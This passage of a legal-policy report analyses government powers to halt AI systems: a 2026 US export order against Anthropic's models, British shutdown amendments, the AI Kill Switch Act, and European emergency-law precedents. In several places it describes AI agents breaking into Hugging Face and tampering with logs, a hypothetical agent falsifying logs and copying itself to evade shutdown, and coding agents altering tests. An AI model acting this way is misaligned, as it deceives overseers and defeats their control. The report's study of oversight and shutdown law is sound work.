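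Such letters were not new, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions the letter cited. One covers exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Britons and Canadians, and did not name any military intelligence use.

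The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a separate letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had first consulted other agencies and the public, as the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that an "is informed" letter did not need such a review (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of these letters in general, but it does not obviously answer the question about emerging technology, which has its own procedure.

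The biggest doubt is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Sending a model's weights abroad probably does, because anyone who has them can run the model. Giving the weights to a foreign employee in California can also count, because one rule treats the release of technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. But a customer in Paris who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the provider's servers. The bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it.

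The government has two main replies. The first is that access may eventually give away much of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The second, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That argument could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is harder to use against a model that mostly helps people write emails and fix spreadsheets.

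An export lawyer quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, because it makes sense to stop a possible leak first and argue about the technical details later. That is a good reason to have an emergency power, but it does not show that Congress created one here. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

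### Why no court decided

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. Its main protection was being able to talk to the officials who had issued the order. The order contained no reasons, and on the evening it arrived the company had been told of the evidence only orally. It could apply for a licence, but nobody had told it what it needed to show. When the EU banned RT France in 2022, the broadcaster got no prior hearing either, but judges examined the Council's evidence within five months.

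Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to annul the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company also planned to seek an injunction but dropped the case after access returned.

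The controls lasted 18 days, which was long enough to disrupt a business but too short for a full trial. American federal courts normally will not rule on a dispute that is over, whereas France's Council of State annulled the TikTok block ten months after the government had lifted it. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A future claimant would probably have to argue, as Legion did, that the department had no power to make the order.

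The threat of another order may now matter more than the law behind it. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government, and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to approved customers at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at [its] disposal" if they do not use the voluntary system.

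### What the order meant for Europe

European customers lost Fable the same evening as everyone else, although no European authority had asked for this. Governments, companies and research institutions that used Mythos to defend their networks lost it without notice, and so did NATO, according to The Next Web (2026). The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Access was partly restored on 26 June, but only for American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

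The EU powers described earlier let officials take a model off the market, but none could have made Anthropic keep one running against its own government's order. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, responded to the order by calling for cooperation (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) went further and urged European states and companies to reduce their dependence on foreign technology.

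If a model from California were attacking its hospitals, a European government might welcome this American power, because asking the US government to act could stop the model's public service sooner than a formal procedure in Brussels. But the US government would have to agree, and the British request shows that even a close ally may have little influence. An American order could also cut off tools that European defenders were using during an attack. An open-weight model on their own machines, like the one Hugging Face used in July, would keep working.

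### Other federal powers

The June order worked because Anthropic was selling its models to foreigners. Like the EU's power to withdraw a model from the market, it would have done little about the July attack on Hugging Face. Perez notes that Congress has not passed a law for stopping AI systems, although members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that month. Officials would have to adapt older laws. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, assesses many of them.

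The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president make companies put government contracts first. In theory, officials could order a data centre to give all its computing power to a government job, which would push out the dangerous system. That would be a very strange use of the act, since the government used it during the pandemic to get more masks and ventilators made, not to stop production. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, but no president has done so since the Cold War. The act's power to demand information fits better, since officials could use it to find out which companies were running a model. Congress last renewed the act in 2019, for six years, so its main powers would have needed another renewal in 2025.

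The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the usual basis for American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency, the government can block transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, so the act is much better suited to stopping a foreign company's agents from attacking American banks than to dealing with an American laboratory that has lost control of its own agents. The act also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argued that this exemption covers Fable's answers, but no court has decided the question.

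Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 seems closer to a real shutdown power. In a national emergency, it lets the president shut down radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. Computers emit some radiation, so a government lawyer might argue that the section covers a data centre. According to the 2024 memorandum, this reading is possible, but courts probably wouldn't accept it. A president would need at least a very obvious emergency to justify using a law about radio navigation against an AI model.

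The Federal Trade Commission can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices. Some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data, which is a more permanent result than most shutdown orders can achieve. But a settlement can take months or years to reach, so the commission's powers would suit a chatbot that was defrauding its users better than an attack that had started that morning.

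The government can also prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. The June executive order told the attorney general to prioritize such cases. Prosecution may deter criminals, but it does not stop an AI agent that is already running.

### Cutting the electricity

If nobody will switch off the machines, officials might try to cut their power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. The study treats a power cut as the last of six steps, after monitoring the system, cutting off its accounts, having the developer shut down the model, having the data centre shut down the machines, and forcing network companies to disconnect the site.

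In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The model's developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gave the developer no control over it. The firm notices nothing because the agent supplies it with false logs. Cutting off the agent's known accounts does not work either, because it has created others that nobody has listed.

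American electricity law has no procedure for urgently disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing to people elsewhere, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). If the companies involved refused to act, the government would probably need a court order, and the AI agent could copy itself to another site while lawyers prepared the case.

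The study covers moderately dangerous systems running on identifiable machines. In a catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. A power cut would be useless against an agent that could move to new machines faster than anyone could find it and issue an order.

Even a lawful power cut might not work, because large data centres have their own backup supply. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. In July 2024, sixty data centres in northern Virginia dropped off the grid at the same moment, according to da Costa's *What Happens To The Power Grid If Thousands of AI Data Centers*. They had been using 1,500 megawatts, enough for more than a million homes. In a later incident near Washington, a power line failed and data centres using twice as much electricity switched to backup within about 30 seconds. The grid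 took 11 minutes to settle, and lights flickered as far away as Chicago, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*.

Disconnecting many data centres at once could therefore disrupt the electricity supply of millions of people while the AI system kept running on diesel generators. Congress could authorise officials to disconnect a site, but they would also have to stop its generators. That would require the operator's help or people inside the building, and with either, it would be simpler to switch off the computers.

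## New shutdown powers proposed in Britain and the United States

In 2026, politicians in Britain and the United States proposed powers specifically for stopping AI systems. A government with such a power would not have to stretch an export control law, as the US Commerce Department did in June. The British proposals were amendments to a cyber security bill that was still before Parliament in late October, and the main American proposal had not got beyond a committee.

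### Last-resort powers over data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel made the first British proposal in May, as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. His clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would let a secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives. The clause would also require ministers to report every six months on the danger from superintelligence. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on it with Sobel, notes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it could therefore become the first law to define superintelligence.

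MPs debated the clause on 16 June but did not add it to the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then put a revised version to the House of Lords, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). A minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there is a security or operational compromise of a computer system that the bill protects, such as a water company's
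- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, weaken national security significantly, or do severe, large-scale harm to human life

Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it can compromise critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. His clause would not quite do that, because it applies only once a compromise exists. However, the bill elsewhere counts unauthorised access as a compromise, so ministers would have to wait for a break-in but not for damage. The clause would therefore cover an AI agent hiding in the electricity grid's control systems, but not a chatbot teaching people to make a dangerous virus, since that involves no break-in.

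If the clause had passed, ministers would have gained this power only after a minister wrote regulations conferring it. The minister could have decided not to, because under the clause's first line regulations "may" confer the power.

The most useful part is probably the duty to prepare. The regulations would have to require data centre operators and AI providers to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, give ministers a secure way to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. The Civil Contingencies Act already lets ministers order a shutdown in some emergencies, but only once an emergency has begun or is about to begin, which is too late to start installing the equipment.

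The enforcement rules need more work. A company manager who breached the preparation duties could go to prison for up to two years, but the clause does not expressly make it a crime to ignore the shutdown order itself. Ministers could correct this in the regulations, because the list of duties is open-ended.

The Lords version also adds a subsection on sentencing without updating the references to later subsections, so the passage on a company's right to go to the High Court refers to the sentencing rules instead of the minister's powers to close premises and turn off systems. A judge could probably work out what Parliament had meant, but a company whose business was at stake would raise the mistake. Even in Sobel's version, which has the right references, the special right to go to the High Court applies only when officials step in to enforce the rules. A company that obeyed the order would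 have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would allow earlier action. It would let the government's AI Security Institute set safety standards for frontier systems and suspend a system that did not meet them, if its capabilities posed a material risk to the computers behind essential services. This could cover a new model that was capable of attacking the electricity grid but had not tried to. Neither the Civil Contingencies Act nor the last-resort powers would cover such a model.

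The Lords debated these amendments in Grand Committee, which does not hold votes, so a single objection blocks an amendment there. The government preferred powers of its own.

### What the British government proposed

In August the British government proposed a power to stop essential services from using risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). A minister could, for example, order an electricity company to stop using or remove a supplier's software if its use created or could create a risk to national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. The full text is in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026).

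The order would bind the customer in Britain, so the government would not have to enforce it against a foreign provider. If a Californian company's agents were damaging the systems of British power stations that used them, the minister could order the stations to remove the agents without the company's cooperation. The order would not stop agents attacking from outside, or a chatbot that the public was using at home.

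Parliament would first have to approve regulations listing the organisations that can receive these orders. In an urgent case, a minister could sign the regulations first and seek approval within 28 days, much as ministers did for the lockdowns. Parliament would not vote on the individual orders. The minister would normally have to consult the customer and the supplier, but could skip this if there was no time or if it would harm national security. The minister could also forbid the customer to reveal that the order existed.

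Clause 43 of the bill already contained a related power to direct regulated organisations when a threat to their systems endangers national security. The government's amendments would extend it to other organisations that essential services depend on. Since the bill treats large data centres as essential services, a minister might use clause 43 to make one disconnect a customer's machines. That would be easiest to justify if the agents had broken into the data centre. If somebody had rented the machines legitimately and was using them to attack a hospital elsewhere, the operator could argue that its own systems were working properly.

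On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems act beyond their instructions (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services.

A week later the government tabled a clause on loss of control of AI agents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world and give the government very broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems.

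The Lords agreed to this clause on 26 October, but the Commons still had to consider the Lords' changes before the bill could become law. The government also plans to consult the industry and write further regulations under the clause, so the clause would probably be of little use in an attack this winter. In the longer term, inspectors could check whether a provider is able to see what its own agents are doing, which OpenAI could not do in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

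### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). OpenAI had taken responsibility for the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. But the bill's text, *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The drafters probably did not know about the attack, which may explain why the bill fits it rather badly.

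The bill covers companies that sell access to AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to suspend individual accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do any of this after a "covered incident", which means that, outside structured testing, the system has:

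- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The July attack seems to meet the last two conditions, since the agents tampered with their logs and nobody had asked them to break into another company. OpenAI could have argued that the attack happened during a test. The government would answer that a test has to take place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The bill also defines a covered company partly by whether it offers the technology to others, and OpenAI had not offered anyone the prototype that led the attack. A court might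 still accept an order, but the drafters could remove both doubts with a few words.

The revenue threshold leaves a bigger gap. The medium-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, whose agent attacked hospitals from rented data-centre space, would probably earn too little for the bill to apply. The government could order the model's developer to act, but the developer had no control over the agent. The data centre would not have to obey an order if it only rented out the machines. The British clause is better here because it covers data centres directly.

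The bill is also weaker against people who deliberately use AI to do harm. If criminals told an agent to attack a hospital and it obeyed, it would be pursuing its operator's intended goal. The secretary might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage before acting, and would then rely on the developer not having intended the attack. The British clause applies whether or not the AI system acted on its own.

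Some of the deadlines are generous. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, so under this rule it could have waited until 4 August to tell the government. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A provider whose off switch failed during an attack could try to use this exception to avoid a fine.

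On 6 August, Ted Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 (Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as H.R. 9917, in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### The proposals compared

The table compares the three proposals that would let a government order somebody to stop using or running an AI system.

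| | Clement-Jones's last-resort powers | British supplier bans | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A compromised computer system and a catastrophic risk, with AI as a cause | An actual or possible national security risk from using a supplier | A covered incident has occurred |
| Standard of evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe | The minister considers that the risk exists and the order is necessary and proportionate | The secretary "determines" it, with no stated standard |
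| Who decides | A secretary of state | A secretary of state or the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, another minister | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the intelligence director |
| Who must obey | Data centres and providers of widely used AI systems | Listed organisations that run or support essential services | Large commercial AI providers |
| Duty to build and test an off switch | Both | Neither | Must maintain one, with no express duty to test it |
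| Time limit on the order | None | None, though the bill provides for reviews | None |
| Court review | High Court, after officials step in to enforce the rules | Ordinary judicial review | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison and a fine, for breaching the preparation duties | A financial penalty | $20 million a day |
| Restart | After an incident report and steps to prevent a repeat | When the minister changes or withdraws the order | No rule |

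None of the proposed powers requires a judge to approve a shutdown order in advance, which makes sense if an attack is spreading. They also have no time limit, which is harder to defend. Britain's lockdown regulations had an expiry date, though ministers kept replacing them.

Under the American bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. This gives the company more protection than Anthropic had in June, but 48 hours is often too short to repair anything, and the June controls lasted 18 days. A company in the same position could go to the appeals court, but the judges would probably focus on whether the order was lawful when the secretary made it. The bill contains no procedure for a company that has since fixed the problem to get the order lifted.

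The British clause sets conditions for restarting, but nobody has to confirm that a company has met them. The rule also fits an AI provider better than a data centre. If one data centre customer's AI agent caused the emergency, hundreds of other customers might have to wait while the operator investigated software it had never seen.

The American fine is large even for an AI company. But the government would have to give the company notice and a hearing before imposing it, so the company could keep an illegal system running for a while before it had to pay. The bill also lets the attorney general ask a federal court to intervene, including when a violation is about to occur. This would be quicker than a fine if the judge granted the request.

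### Are these powers too dangerous to create?

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when this would be justified. The British clause and the American bill both specify who decides, but the bigger problem is the American bill's condition for using the power.

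The government never has to meet its clear threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage, because any one of the four kinds of incident is enough. If an agent is told to fix a program and instead alters the test to make its work look correct, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal and concealed an action. Ordinary coding assistants could do this without hurting anybody. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, so a nationwide shutdown over a falsified test would be unlawful, but a company would still have to persuade a court of that after losing its customers.

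The British trigger is much narrower. A minister could use the clause only if a system had been compromised and the risk was catastrophic, so a government could not honestly use it against a chatbot that had only embarrassed the government. Terms such as "large-scale" and "significant" still leave room for argument.

Officials could also get used to the power and threaten companies with it in ordinary disputes. The American bill does little to prevent this. It requires the secretary to report each order to Congress but sets no deadline. A British minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses, but neither House would have to vote on whether to continue the shutdown.

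The supporters' best reply is that governments will act even without a dedicated law. Ted Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, Lieu's office, 2026). The June order supports his argument, since the Commerce Department acted under a law that may not have covered chatbots. The Kill Switch Act would have required a covered incident, and the bypass that Amazon's researchers found would probably not have been one.

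But the bill would not stop the department from using export controls again. An official who could not meet the new conditions could use the old law instead, so companies would get the bill's better protection only when the government chose to use the bill. This is a reason to limit the older powers too, but the government still seems to need a proper shutdown power. If AI agents were shutting down hospitals, a minister with no suitable law would probably improvise, and patients would depend on a judge upholding the minister's actions.

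Shutting down a data centre could also do serious damage. In the debate on his clause, Sobel quoted the government as saying that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation", and added that most of Britain's are in Greater London, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). He meant this as a reason to protect them, but it is also a reason for caution about switching one off. His clause does not require the minister to consider the data centre's other customers, or to try suspending one account first. Human rights law would still require the order to be proportionate, but including narrower options in the clause would be safer.

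The American bill handles this better. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider responses such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. However, these duties would not apply to the emergency order itself. The order would only have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the secretary could lawfully issue one without asking which hospitals were using the model. The provider would have to warn its users as soon as practicable, but only after receiving the order.

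Some supporters think these laws address only part of the danger. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers are necessary but that dependence on foreign technology already gives other governments a kill switch over British services. His company would benefit if more British customers avoided American providers, but Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, raised the same concern in the June debate, four days after Washington's order had cut off Fable's British users. A British shutdown law could not force an American company to restore access to a model.

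## How parliaments and courts checked emergency rules across Europe

During the pandemic, most European parliaments could decide how long an emergency lasted but had little say over the rules ministers made during it. Courts examined those rules more closely, though their final judgments often came after the rules had expired. In Hungary both checks largely failed, and the government was still ruling by emergency decree years later.

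### What parliaments had to approve

*Parliamentary oversight of governments' response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiru, 2023), written for the European Parliament, reviews almost 150 publications on the 27 EU countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada and the United States.

Ten EU countries declared a constitutional state of emergency in the first wave of Covid-19. In eight of them, parliament had to approve either the declaration or an extension. The exceptions were Estonia and, until December 2020, Slovakia. Parliaments had much less control over emergencies declared under ordinary statutes. Fourteen EU countries used such statutes, and parliament had to declare or confirm the emergency only in Germany, France and Latvia.

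Most parliaments could accept or reject an emergency as a whole, but not change the individual rules. In Finland, however, the government must send each emergency decree to parliament immediately, and parliament can repeal all or part of it. In March 2020 members spent two days on the government's first decree and removed provisions they considered excessive.

Other parliaments used the vote on an extension to bargain. Romania's parliament approved an extension in April 2020 on condition that the government report every seven days and justify any new restriction of rights. The Czech parliament refused an extension in February 2021, but within days the government declared a new emergency at the request of regional governors. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* calls the declaration unconstitutional and blames "executive arrogance". A law on AI shutdowns could bar ministers from reissuing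 an order that parliament has rejected, unless the facts have changed.

### Scrutiny during and after the first wave

Several parliaments were least active in the first weeks, when ministers were making some of the strictest rules. Switzerland's parliament broke off its session in mid-March 2020 and did not sit again until early May. In Ireland, lawyers advised that online meetings would be unconstitutional, and ordinary parliamentary committees did not meet until October. In Bulgaria, the parliamentary majority changed the rules so that members could question the government only in writing. Croatia's parliament also restricted debate, but the Constitutional Court struck down that change in October.

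The parliaments that kept working had to hurry. Denmark's parliament passed 25 Covid bills between February and mid-June 2020 and held a public hearing on only one, compared with 97% of its bills in 2019. In Austria, members sometimes introduced an almost empty bill, known as a "carrier rocket", and added the real contents in committee. This saved time but gave outsiders almost nothing to comment on.

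Opposition parties often supported their governments at first and became more critical after the first wave of Covid-19. In Austria, they controlled the upper house and several times used it to delay laws. One delay led to changes in a bill that might have allowed event organisers to turn away people without a contact-tracing app. In March 2021, the Finnish parliamentary committee that checks bills against the constitution rejected a plan to restrict movement. It found that the exceptions were badly defined and that the government could have achieved its aim in other ways. The government then withdrew the bill.

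Chiru reports several explanations for why some parliaments did better than others. Engler and colleagues compared 34 European countries and found that governments took more power where the rule of law was already weaker. Bolleyer and Salát compared six countries and found that politically unified governments in France, Hungary and Britain weakened parliament's formal role more than coalitions did in Germany, Italy and Switzerland. Griglio, however, thinks disagreements within Spain's coalition made the government rely more on decree-laws. Bolleyer and Salát's six countries are too few to settle whether coalitions weaken parliaments less.

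A parliament's formal powers can also be a poor guide to what it does. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, scored how far emergency measures limited parliaments' law-making up to June 2021. Of the 26 countries in Chiru's analysis, it found no limits in about half, including Spain and Italy. Yet Spain's parliament passed no new laws between March and August 2020, while the government issued 22 decree-laws. Italy's parliament passed three ordinary bills between February and mid-June, compared with ten in the same months of 2019.

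The Spanish and Italian parliaments kept their powers but spent much of their time processing government decrees. By the end of July, Spain's lower house had approved 19 of the 21 decree-laws issued. Italy's parliament had converted 8 of 16 decree-laws into law and amended all 8, so it had more influence than the number of ordinary bills suggests.

### Inquiries

France, Latvia, Slovenia and the United States set up special parliamentary inquiries into the pandemic response. The French National Assembly's majority dissolved its own committee in January 2021. Belgium's parliament chose a special committee, which met about fifty times with a team of experts and produced recommendations that parliament adopted. In Spain, the governing majority would not support an inquiry. Austria's parliament could not start one because its rules allowed only one inquiry committee at a time, and one was already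 investigating a corruption scandal.

Denmark's parliament gave five professors six months to investigate the early response. They could read government documents but could not interview ministers or civil servants. In 2021 parliament also created a permanent scrutiny committee, which first examined the killing of the country's farmed mink.

In November 2020 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must kill all their mink, about 15 million animals, because a mutated form of the coronavirus was spreading on the farms. The government then admitted that it had no legal basis for ordering the killing of healthy mink outside the affected areas. The agriculture minister resigned, and in December parliament passed a law providing that basis. In 2022, long after the mink had been killed, a commission of inquiry found that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading.

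A government could make a similar mistake by ordering a company to delete an AI model when suspending it would have been enough. If a court later found that the order had no legal basis, the company could restart a suspended model but might need months to train a replacement for a deleted one.

### More oversight but harsher rules

Formally declaring an emergency seems to keep the government under closer control, but it is also associated with harsher restrictions. Across 23 European countries, the ten governments that declared a state of emergency gained less extra power on average than those that relied on epidemic or disaster law. But the ten restricted movement more severely in all three waves of the pandemic, and public gatherings more severely after the first wave.

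One possible reason is that a state of emergency allows blanket restrictions, whereas officials using an epidemic law have to justify each measure separately. Countries that relied on epidemic laws also adjusted their restrictions more as infections rose and fell.

These are simple averages, so the stricter countries may just have had worse epidemics. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that severity did not predict which governments declared an emergency in the first wave. The best predictor was how much power a declaration would give them. But severity could still have affected how strict the rules were once an emergency had begun. The two groups of countries also overlap in practice, because the ten include France and Italy, whose emergencies rested on ordinary statutes.

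### What courts struck down

*The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries during the first months of the pandemic, recording the legal basis of each country's response and any resistance from courts, legislatures or regional governments. It found that courts enforced the procedures for declaring an emergency, weighed restrictions against public health, and sometimes ordered governments to do more. Ginsburg and Versteeg add in a summary of their findings that courts also supervised decisions to postpone elections.

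Courts could review a rule carefully and still uphold it. In Germany, people had filed more than 1,000 applications for interim relief by the end of May 2020, and most challenges failed, according to the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*. Fabbrini's *COVID-19, Human Rights and Judicial Review in Transatlantic Perspective* collects over 300 rulings by the highest courts in the EU and the United States up to June 2023. European courts consistently upheld mask rules and vaccine mandates, but in January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or testing.

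A meaningful success rate is hard to calculate from such collections, because many of the early German applications were probably weak, while the highest courts mostly hear disputes that somebody has already fought through the lower courts. The grounds on which governments lost are more informative.

In July 2020, Austria's Constitutional Court ruled against two of the health minister's emergency rules. The first banned people from entering public places in general, with some exceptions. The statute only allowed bans on entering particular places, so most of the ban had no legal basis. The second kept most shops larger than 400 square metres closed in late April but let DIY stores and garden centres of any size open. The judges found no justification for this unequal treatment and no record of the minister's reasons in the files. A minister who switched off one company's chatbot but not a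 rival's with the same fault would face the same objection, so officials should record the reason for the difference when they issue the order.

In Belgium, ministers restricted daily life for a year, mainly under a civil security law. In March 2021 a Brussels court gave the state 30 days to correct the legal basis. An appeal court overturned the ruling in June, but parliament passed a dedicated pandemic law the next month.

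In April 2020, Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled against an order that had kept everyone under 18 or over 65 at home for a month. The ruling dealt mainly with whether the order was proportionate. Under the standard summarised in the Venice Commission's *e-Bulletin on Constitutional Case-Law*, restrictions this severe need a legal basis, a strict time limit and regular review.

Courts sometimes ruled against parliaments. In June 2020, Romania's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that had given parliament a vote on the "state of alert", the statutory regime that followed the country's state of emergency.

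Some courts ruled within days and others took years:

| Country | Restriction | Time from its start to the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | First lockdown | 5 days | The government had to clarify or reconsider exemptions |
| Netherlands | Curfew | 24 days | Wrong legal basis, reversed ten days later |
| Czech Republic | Limits on movement and shops | About a month | Wrong authority |
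| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Confinement by age | About a month | Disproportionate |
| Austria | Entry ban | 4 months | No legal basis for most of it |
| Germany | Federal curfew | 7 months | Upheld |
| England | First lockdown | 8 months | Upheld |
| Spain | Home confinement | 16 months | Wrong type of emergency |
| Germany | Bavarian stay-at-home rule | 32 months | Disproportionate |

These cases are prominent rather than representative, but the Dutch and Czech rulings suggest that a missing or doubtful legal basis is the most likely reason for a court to overturn an AI shutdown order during the attack. A judge can compare an order with the wording of a statute in an afternoon, but may need technical evidence that nobody has yet collected to decide whether a milder measure would have worked.

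### The European Convention on Human Rights

When a state derogates from the Convention under Article 15, its measures must go no further than the emergency strictly requires, and it must tell the secretary general of the Council of Europe what it has done and why. It may never suspend certain protections, such as the ban on torture. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights defined an emergency threatening "the life of the nation" as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. An AI attack that cut off a country's electricity for a week might qualify.

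Ten of the 47 states then in the Council of Europe derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights because of Covid-19: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain imposed lockdowns without derogating and relied on the Convention's ordinary exceptions for protecting health.

Supporters of derogation argue that it marks harsh measures as exceptional. If judges approve a lockdown under the normal rules, they may lower the standard for later cases. Opponents worry that governments will treat a derogation as permission to go further than they need to.

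The European Court of Human Rights has not settled this dispute. In *Terheş v Romania* (2021), a member of the European Parliament complained that Romania's 52-day lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. The judges rejected the complaint because he could leave home for various reasons and nobody was watching him individually, so they did not need to consider Romania's derogation.

Switzerland banned public events from March to May 2020 without derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights. A Geneva trade union association challenged the ban, and in March 2022 the European Court of Human Rights found by four votes to three that it violated the freedom of assembly. In November 2023, more than three and a half years after the ban began, the court's 17-judge Grand Chamber rejected the case because the association had not first made proper use of the Swiss courts. A Spanish union got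 a national ruling before its planned car protest on 1 May 2020, but lost at the European court in 2024.

An older judgment, *Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012), may be more relevant to AI. To block one website that allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder, the Turkish authorities blocked all of Google Sites, including a doctoral student's unrelated academic pages. The Strasbourg court found a violation of free expression because the law did not provide for such a broad block and the Turkish judges had not considered its effect on other users. If a government blocked a whole AI service over one dangerous function, users could rely on the Convention as well as on national law.

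The other case, *A. and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), concerned a law that Britain passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, derogating so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The judges accepted that there was an emergency but found the detention disproportionate because British suspects posed a similar threat and remained free. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 also singled out foreigners. Losing access to a chatbot is far less serious than being detained, but a European government that copied the order would still have to explain why citizens could not misuse the model in the same way.

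### Hungary's open-ended law

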